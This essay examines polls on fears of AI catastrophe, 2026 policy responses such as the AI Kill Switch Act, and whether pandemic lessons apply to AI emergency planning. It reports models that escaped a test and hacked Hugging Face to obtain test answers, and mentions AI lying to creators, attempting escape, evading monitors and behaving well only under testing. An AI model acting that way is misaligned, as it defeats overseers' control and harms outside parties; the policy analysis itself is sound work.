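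| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | What the question was about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September | 1,277 adults | AI companies not going far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried |
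| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | US adults | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Two of the polls have a 73% result, but they measure different things. Someone who told Reuters/Ipsos that companies were doing too little might have been thinking of lost jobs or hacked banks. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it by themselves, and 52% chose the humans and 33% the agents.

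The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes another poll, published in early October, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A truck driver in Minnesota brought up *The Terminator* and said people relate to it, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

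Polls outside the United States get similar answers when they ask similar questions. In Russia, 59% of 1,800 adults questioned in early November called fears of losing control of AI definitely or somewhat justified, and 31% called them exaggerated. (Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) rounds the first figure up to "more than 60%".) Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the American poll on the pace of AI, people under 30 were. In Britain, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards existed, and another 18% wanted to stop developing them altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Almost one in four said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. This answer is at least about behaviour rather than opinion, but nobody checked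 it, and using a chatbot less does little to prevent a catastrophe.

Americans' concern about AI has grown since 2023, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned about AI ending humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in late September. But in Politico's poll, the same share of Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

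Polls show little sign that the events of the summer of 2026 changed public opinion. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the poll's margin of error. In both March and September, Quinnipiac found that about 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

### How the question changes the answer

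"Concerned" is an ambiguous word in a poll, because some respondents will answer based on how likely they think extinction is and others based on how bad it would be. A person who puts the chance at 1% can truthfully and reasonably say "very concerned". "Moderate risk" is also ambiguous. In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause within a century at 5%, so some of the 63% in Politico's poll may have had a small probability in mind.

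Asking whether extinction is likely produces much lower figures. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that humanity would probably go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the difference from Quinnipiac's 73% could be a real change over the summer, but most of it probably comes from the wording, given how little the other measures moved.

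Even 27% may overstate settled belief, because some people seem to call almost any catastrophe somewhat likely when a pollster suggests it. In an older poll, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. In that poll, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion.

Making people choose among threats helps a little. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Nuclear war led with 55%, well below the 70% it got when people could say yes to every threat, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. The wording of the question matters too. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so at least as many people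 should be concerned about this as about AI, yet both liberals and conservatives were more concerned when the question named AI. The polls come from different dates, but naming AI probably brings a more definite danger to mind.

Poll results on AI policy depend more on the options offered than on how the question is framed. In 2023, YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause in AI development, giving one group no context, one an argument in favour, and one arguments on both sides. Support stayed between 58% and 61%. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause, which on its own would suggest that the country is split. Quinnipiac offered four options, and more than three-quarters of respondents wanted something slower than the present pace: 30% chose to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% chose to slow down.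 CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

### Worry and votes

Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, about 93% (25 of the 27 percentage points) left AI out of their top two. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

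The headline's "don't care" is too strong. A voter can list only two issues, and the cost of food may always be one of them. An issue also does little to help voters choose between parties if they see no difference between them on it. In the October poll on the pace of AI, few Americans thought either party was better at handling it, so someone who feared extinction most would not have known how to vote. Still, a politician reading these results would see little risk in doing nothing, and voters rarely notice prevention even when they want it.

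By November AI had become an election issue, mainly because of the data centres that run it. Large majorities of voters opposed having one built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and more than half called the subject a major factor in their vote. But in exit polls for CBS News (2026), voters most often named the economy as the most important issue, followed by the state of democracy. The anger at data centres is more about electricity bills, water and noise than extinction. As with flood relief and airport security, voters respond to what they can see.

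*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept of the two largest networks of AI super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums. The networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races in the general election. Candidates apparently did not want to be seen with the industry. That gives legislators some room to regulate AI, but a backlash over power bills could just as easily lead to rules about electricity prices as to rules about catastrophic risk.

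### Legislators and officials

There is much less survey evidence on the people who would write the rules. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023 and found that most favoured government oversight of AI, while many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. But local officials do not supervise the leading AI companies, and a survey from 2023 is old in this field. The 498 elected officials in Caviola and colleagues' experiments on warnings answered questions about lost revenue, not AI. Nor can officials' views be inferred from polls of the public, since on natural disasters state legislators leaned further towards relief than their voters did.

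Politicians' public statements are easier to find but harder to interpret. In September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined the same forum in Washington to demand a stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to make AI cooperation central to his country's G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about extinction. These few people chose to speak, so their statements reveal little about the views of the several hundred members of Congress who have said nothing.

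### From the warnings to September 2026

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

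Trump's administration became less relaxed in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed security officials and bank regulators. Kahn and Forlini (2026) describe what followed in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. In early June, he signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Later that week, the government put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

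On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its internal network, but it did not know whose system it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public, though the intruder had reached some internal data. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the intruder was its own. Without being told to, two of its models, one of them unreleased, had got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test they were taking.

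Researchers had warned of this kind of behaviour for years, and officials had often dismissed the warnings. Peter Wallich, who used to work for the British government's AI Security Institute, called the incident "a clear warning shot". Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded mandatory independent testing. The day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

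The next warnings came from inside the companies. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the danger, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. That month, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), Sanders proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race. The House was in recess until November, so Congress had little chance to act quickly.

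### Binding rules and voluntary pledges

Counting announcements would exaggerate how much governments have done. The table separates the measures that companies must obey from those they may ignore.

| Measure | Date | Force | What it asks of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Binding | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
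| California's law on the most advanced models | January 2026 | Binding | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents |
| Trump's executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government early access to new models |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Binding for two weeks | Withdraw the models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Proposed | Report incidents, be able to shut systems down |
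| Sanders's bill | September 2026 | Proposed | Do not develop superintelligence |
| Executives' call to slow down | September 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing enforceable |

The export controls were the toughest American measure, and the government imposed them within days because the legal power already existed. But that power was meant for controlling trade, and officials used it over a weakness in one product's defences against hacking. Nothing required them to do the same for a more dangerous model. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that this improvised use of the power also raises serious due process problems, because a company has no settled procedure for contesting it.

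Giving governments access to models before release would not necessarily have prevented the July incident, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI and one of the two models had not been released. Wallich says most existing AI regulation does not cover what companies do with models internally. California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, it counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified.

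Public support for stricter rules is very broad. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. People give up nothing by supporting rules in a poll, but when Reuters/Ipsos asked respondents to weigh one goal against another, 73% still thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries.

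### Whether the alarm is a sales pitch

Some critics think the public and Congress are responding to advertising. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI described its own control failure as proof of its models' power. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and security specialists questioned whether the models had escaped or the company had built a bad enclosure. Klonick thinks OpenAI turned an embarrassment into a product demonstration shortly before selling shares to the public, though she does not think it staged the attack.

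David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead accuses Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain complicated rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He is describing regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The July incident fits Klonick's accusation better than this one, because OpenAI did not call for regulation afterwards, when fear would have been most useful.

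The public is less cynical than either of them. About half of the respondents in Politico's poll believed that AI leaders meant their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

If the warnings are marketing, they don't seem to be working well. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI’s Credibility Problem*, an opinion piece by an AI enthusiast, complains that Amodei's talk of catastrophe is turning the public against the whole industry, and asks why he keeps building the technology if he is so afraid of it. One answer, though a convenient one for the executive, is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until a government makes them stop.

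Political spending is better evidence of what companies want than speeches are. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network set up to support the industry's preferred regulations and punish candidates who oppose them. The couple gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and groups that want tougher rules have donors too. But the donation suggests that legislators should ask industry leaders who call for a slowdown which binding duties they would accept.

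A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Hugging Face reported the break-in before it knew who was responsible, and researchers with no shares to sell had predicted something like it. The dispute mostly affects the choice of remedy. Klonick considers AI companies "ordinary firms that cut corners" and prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, and liability for harm to outsiders over a kill switch. Someone who fears extinction could support all three, and the AI Kill Switch Act already includes mandatory incident reports.

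### Present harms and distant ones

A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into steps and finds most of them doubtful. One step is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, which then crowded out other concerns. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development led to the talk of extinction. The paper gives more weight to the possibility that executives use distant dangers to argue that they should regulate themselves.

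Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, in which participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read. This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, at least in the minutes after reading a headline.

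A legislature is different because its committee time and budget are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the experiments, points out that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can push documented harms out of view. Testing that claim would require comparing what regulators worked on before and after extinction became a common topic. The effect may depend on the rule. An incident-reporting law would cover both a chatbot that defrauds pensioners and one that attacks another company, while a ban on superintelligence would not address the fraud.

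## Does the record on past disasters apply to AI?

Legislators who make time to consider AI catastrophe have no past case to study, so the people advising them argue from other disasters, most often COVID-19. Pessimists think the pandemic was an easier test than AI will be, and that governments failed it. Optimists think AI differs from a virus in ways that make governments more likely to act. Sceptics doubt that the comparison reveals much about AI.

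### COVID-19 as the easier test

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made an early version of the pessimists' case in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a "slow takeoff", AI transforms the economy over years instead of suddenly. By the definition she uses, world output would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the normal rate of about 3%, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast.

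Krakovna argues that most institutions wasted the chances COVID-19 gave them to learn from earlier outbreaks, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. A slow AI takeoff might seem safer because it would offer the same chances, with weaker AI systems in place of earlier outbreaks. The lessons institutions had learned from SARS did not work against a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's notice from China and mostly did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus overblown, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. South Korea and Taiwan did better after earlier coronavirus outbreaks, but no country has had an AI catastrophe to learn from. A later comment on Krakovna's essay is a little more hopeful, because governments generally reacted faster to the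 Omicron variant than to the original virus.

*Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* compares the money that governments promised after COVID-19 to prepare for the next pandemic with the money they delivered. It concludes that "pandemic warning shots are easy mode". AI is the harder case because there might be only one warning, whereas natural outbreaks recur.

The essay's figures are good evidence that Congress underfunds preparedness, but weaker evidence that societies in general do. The United States delivered about $770 million of a proposed $88.2 billion, but Congress had never approved the proposal. The Pandemic Fund received slightly more than the $3 billion that donors pledged. The essay says the EU health emergency authority received €3.28 billion of a promised €4.5 billion, but the yearly sums it lists add up to about €3.64 billion, and the deadline is not until 2027.

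Gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, is a closer parallel to AI because people choose to create the danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that experts still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. Even a small chance that it did seems a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments, which only a few scientists perform. The United States moved in 2025 to stop funding such work, but countries have done little or nothing to coordinate. Some virologists defend the research as a way to spot dangerous viruses early, so not everyone who opposes a ban has ignored a warning. Still, if governments can't agree to restrict a small field with little money behind it, they will probably find AI harder to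 restrict.

### What a warning shot would have to do

Many people who accept this record still hope that a smaller AI disaster will shock governments into preventing a larger one. One reason for this hope, given in *Preparing for a warning shot*, is that governments mostly react to events, and after an incident they can respond to a failure everybody has seen instead of having to act on a forecast.

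Some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence think such a shock may never come. They list the conditions an event would have to meet to lead to effective action. The table applies these conditions to a pandemic started with the help of AI.

| Condition | A pandemic made with AI's help |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | Plausible, since AI already makes dangerous biology easier and safeguards are imperfect |
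| It comes early enough | Doubtful, because the disease could overwhelm governments while AI development continued |
| People feel its effects | Yes |
| It happens suddenly | Yes |
| It surprises people enough to change their minds | Yes |
| People attribute it to AI | Doubtful |
| It turns people against further AI development | Unlikely, because AI would also help to develop the vaccine |
| Somebody has a suitable policy ready | Depends on work done beforehand |

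It is difficult to tell whether someone used AI to engineer a virus, because the virus itself might carry no sign of it. An AI company could search its records for the maker's conversations, but it might not have kept those records, or might not want to admit what it found. A careful attacker could also split the work among several accounts, or download a model and run it privately.

The list shows how an enormous disaster could fail to produce any rules for AI. Suppose the pandemic happens and each of the other seven conditions has an 80% chance of holding. If they were independent, all seven would hold only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). With five such events, the chance that at least one would meet every condition rises to 69%. Both figures are only illustrations. The 21% is probably too low because the conditions overlap, since a severe event is more likely to be both felt and surprising. But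 people also get used to repeated incidents, which would make the fifth less effective than the first. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It notes that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and the response was mostly indifference. Vaughan described NASA engineers getting used to damaged O-rings in much the same way.

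The condition about turning people against AI also assumes the right response is to restrain its development. Someone who prefers faster vaccines and better disease surveillance to restraint might see the same aftermath as a success.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about crises in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They compare COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and with WannaCry, malicious software that in 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. After the financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter banking rules. The paper attributes this agreement to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it had spread, central banks and other institutions already existed, and they had the authority to act. After WannaCry,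 Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but no international body was responsible for doing the same globally. In the pandemic, governments argued about the virus's origin, experts became political figures, and WHO could not enforce anything.

On this account, an AI failure that froze banks in every large economy would be more likely to lead to rules than a deadlier event whose cause was disputed. Three crises are too few to establish which conditions matter, especially since the researchers chose them. But both lists include agreement about the cause and a prepared response, and governments can work on those in advance.

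### Reasons to expect better

Krakovna's critics replied in 2020 that AI would allow more time. Most governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus whose cases doubled every few days, but two months would be plenty if the important decisions about AI were spread over several years. The critics also argued that faults in weak AI systems would have much the same causes as faults in powerful ones, so developers could fix the problems early. Developers can also decline to release a dangerous system, but nobody can stop every new virus from emerging.

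Krakovna answered that the shortage of protective equipment had been easy to predict, and that people can prevent some pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. The argument about time has also weakened, because more than six of those years have passed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to 12 months. These experts may be wrong, but the five months after Crimson Contagion were not enough for HHS to fix the problems it had found.

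A newer argument is that leaders will act without waiting for a disaster once they realise that AI could kill them personally. Politicians who waited for a flood or an industrial accident before acting were unlikely to be among the victims. A loss of control over AI might kill everyone, so they should treat it more like a threat of war. On this view, nuclear weapons are the better comparison, since governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

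Personal danger may not be enough to make leaders prepare for a catastrophe. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care in April 2020 and Donald Trump in hospital that October, yet Trump's second administration cut pandemic programmes. This is only a partial test, because neither man had much reason to expect the next pandemic to kill him.

The nuclear example is less reassuring than it looks, because governments took the bomb seriously but responded first by building it. Disarmament talks failed in the late 1940s, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two countries eventually had tens of thousands of warheads. They set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. A president who believes AI could decide the next war may want to develop it before China does. Trump gave a similar reason for rejecting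 a ban on superintelligence.

The optimists are more convincing when they say that concern can grow without mass deaths. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. Job losses could also make voters want slower development, even if they never think about extinction. Similarly, warnings about the ozone layer led to action before anyone had found the hole.

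### Whether there is a catastrophe to prepare for

Sceptics object that the argument assumes AI is dangerous. Marani and colleagues could estimate the chance of a severe epidemic by counting past ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Past failures to prepare, such as a government not stocking masks, don't settle that disagreement.

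The sceptics are right about this, but simple arithmetic shows that part of the pessimists' case still holds. The risk of a catastrophe is the chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that society then fails to prevent it. COVID-19 is evidence only about the second chance. Suppose it persuades people to raise their estimate of that chance from 50% to 90%. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of dangerous AI would then raise their estimate of the overall risk from 1% to 1.8%, and someone who thinks there is a 60% chance would raise theirs from 30% to 54%. Both estimates nearly double, but they still differ by a factor of 30.

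Even the smaller estimate could justify a good deal of preparation, given how many people a catastrophe could kill. But it would be a poor basis for halting AI development, which would cost much more than an emergency plan.

Sceptics also warn against reading too much into one event. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that in July "a system that was directed to do something" had simply done it. That is partly fair, since OpenAI had asked its models to find and exploit weaknesses, but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

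### Pandemics and AI compared

The last column of this table gives the effect of each difference on the chances of preparing well for AI.

| | Pandemics | AI catastrophe | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Hundreds of recorded epidemics | None | Worse |
| Speed | Weeks or months to spread worldwide | Years to develop, perhaps minutes to spread | Better for prevention, worse for response |
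| Attribution | Origin often disputed | Company records may help, if they exist | Mixed |
| Known remedies | Vaccines, tests, masks, isolation | No proven way to control very capable systems, but people can choose not to build them | Mixed |
| Who profits | Almost nobody gains from the virus | AI companies, their investors and customers | Worse |
| Whether the hazard adapts | Mutates without foresight | Might work around safeguards on purpose | Worse |

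The lack of past cases makes it hard to decide which preparations to fund. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* points out that AI threats vary much more than biological ones, from a terrorist using AI to design a weapon to an AI system that nobody controls, and that some would come from AI that does not exist yet. Masks are useful against many viruses, and the closest equivalents for AI may be trained staff, reliable contacts at AI companies and a tested way of shutting systems down.

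AI's speed makes an improvised response less likely to work. In 2020 Congress could still pass an emergency budget after the virus had arrived, though the delay did harm. If an AI system spread through computer networks within minutes, officials would have only the powers and equipment they already had. But prevention could be easier than with a virus, because only a few companies build the most powerful models and governments know where those companies are.

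OpenAI identified its models as the intruders five days after Hugging Face reported the attack, but identifying them doesn't explain what went wrong. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI developers unfavourably with NASA, whose engineers worked out the probable causes of the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, then rebuilt the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. They therefore can't be sure that a more capable model won't do the same thing in a new way.

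Profit is probably the most important difference between AI and past disasters. Some businesses lobbied against closures during COVID-19, but they had no financial stake in the virus itself. Airlines fought reinforced cockpit doors over a little extra fuel, and AI companies have much more to lose. Tom's Hardware puts spending on AI infrastructure at more than $1 trillion, and investors want that money back. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it expected to sell substitutes, but an AI company has no obvious substitute for more capable AI. On the other hand, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives AI developers a reason to be cautious.

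A commenter on *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* quotes an article, hosted by the research organisation RAND, that calls the virus "an unthinking adversary". A virus can defeat a vaccine only through chance mutations and natural selection. An AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, so a good result would be weaker evidence of safety. Armies prepare for opponents who think, so preparing is possible, but it requires frequent exercises and plans that change. The British influenza strategy went nine years without an update, and an AI plan that old would be almost useless.

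### Plans for an AI emergency

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a disaster. A smaller group of researchers asks what governments should do if prevention fails. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrows methods from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also don't know when or how the threat will arrive. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency procedures for systems that escape control. Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the task into response (containing the system and ending the threat) and resilience (infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage).

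Incident reporting has advanced furthest. California, New York and the EU now require it, according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*. The nonprofit adds that no US federal plan sets out what to do when a system becomes dangerously capable. Officials might therefore learn of an emergency promptly but have to improvise a response, as HHS did when it needed money and authority in early 2020.

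The Georgetown article proposes drills and a single White House office to coordinate them, modelled on the pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. In one of its scenarios, a whistleblower reveals that a model already in public use can design a new biological weapon. But such an office can be left unable to do its work. The Trump administration had left the pandemic office with almost no staff by mid-2025.

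Exercises have begun, though mostly on narrower problems. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises that the US cybersecurity agency held with companies. The second tested a draft of the guide to sharing information about AI security incidents that the agency published in January 2025. AI companies also hold their own. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that companies have imagined an AI disabling banks, telecommunications, power and water. Private exercises can improve a company's response, but regulators and hospitals learn nothing from them unless they take part or see the results.

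China has gone further in its formal plans. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Chinese guidelines also set severity levels for AI incidents and four phases of response. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the four phases come from the system China already uses for natural disasters and disease outbreaks. That makes the plan familiar to the officials who would carry it out, but it may be another paper plan, since written phases don't show whether China could stop a runaway AI system.

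Emergency powers are the most disputed proposal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the US Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including when a system sabotages an order to shut down, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Officials could start with milder steps, such as cutting the system's computing power.

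The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Legislators usually plan for the last disaster, but this bill might not have covered the July attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to others by companies that had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Those companies would have 15 days to report an incident, three times as long as OpenAI took to come forward.

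A similar bill in the Senate, the AI Emergency Button Act, stalled in September when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass it without a full vote and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul said the bill could reach as far as software that doctors use to check prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Both had a point. Legislators could address Paul's worry by defining the bill's scope better, without waiting for a committee to study superintelligence.

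There are practical objections too. Thierer expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, so somebody would have to find every copy before shutting it down. This matters less for the largest models, which mostly run in data centres, than for models that anyone can download. But shutting down a large model can also do damage. Anthropic had to cut off everyone in June because it could not separate American users from foreign ones, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British users lost access without warning. A hospital or bank that depends on one model therefore needs a backup in case the model becomes dangerous or is ordered shut down.

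Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* describes how Michigan's governor relied during COVID-19 on a 1945 law that allowed indefinite extensions, until the state's supreme court struck it down. Pennsylvania's voters later limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless legislators extend them. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, wants objective triggers and limits on scope and duration set before anyone uses such powers on AI. People who fear an AI catastrophe have reason to want these limits too, because officials may hesitate to use a power that a court is likely to overturn.

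Chatham House also recommends drafting international agreements before a crisis, along with hotlines and joint teams of technical experts. Its model is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when they announced a channel for AI incidents. Drafting early takes little effort, but the pandemic agreement suggests that it will not settle the hardest question, what each country has to give up.
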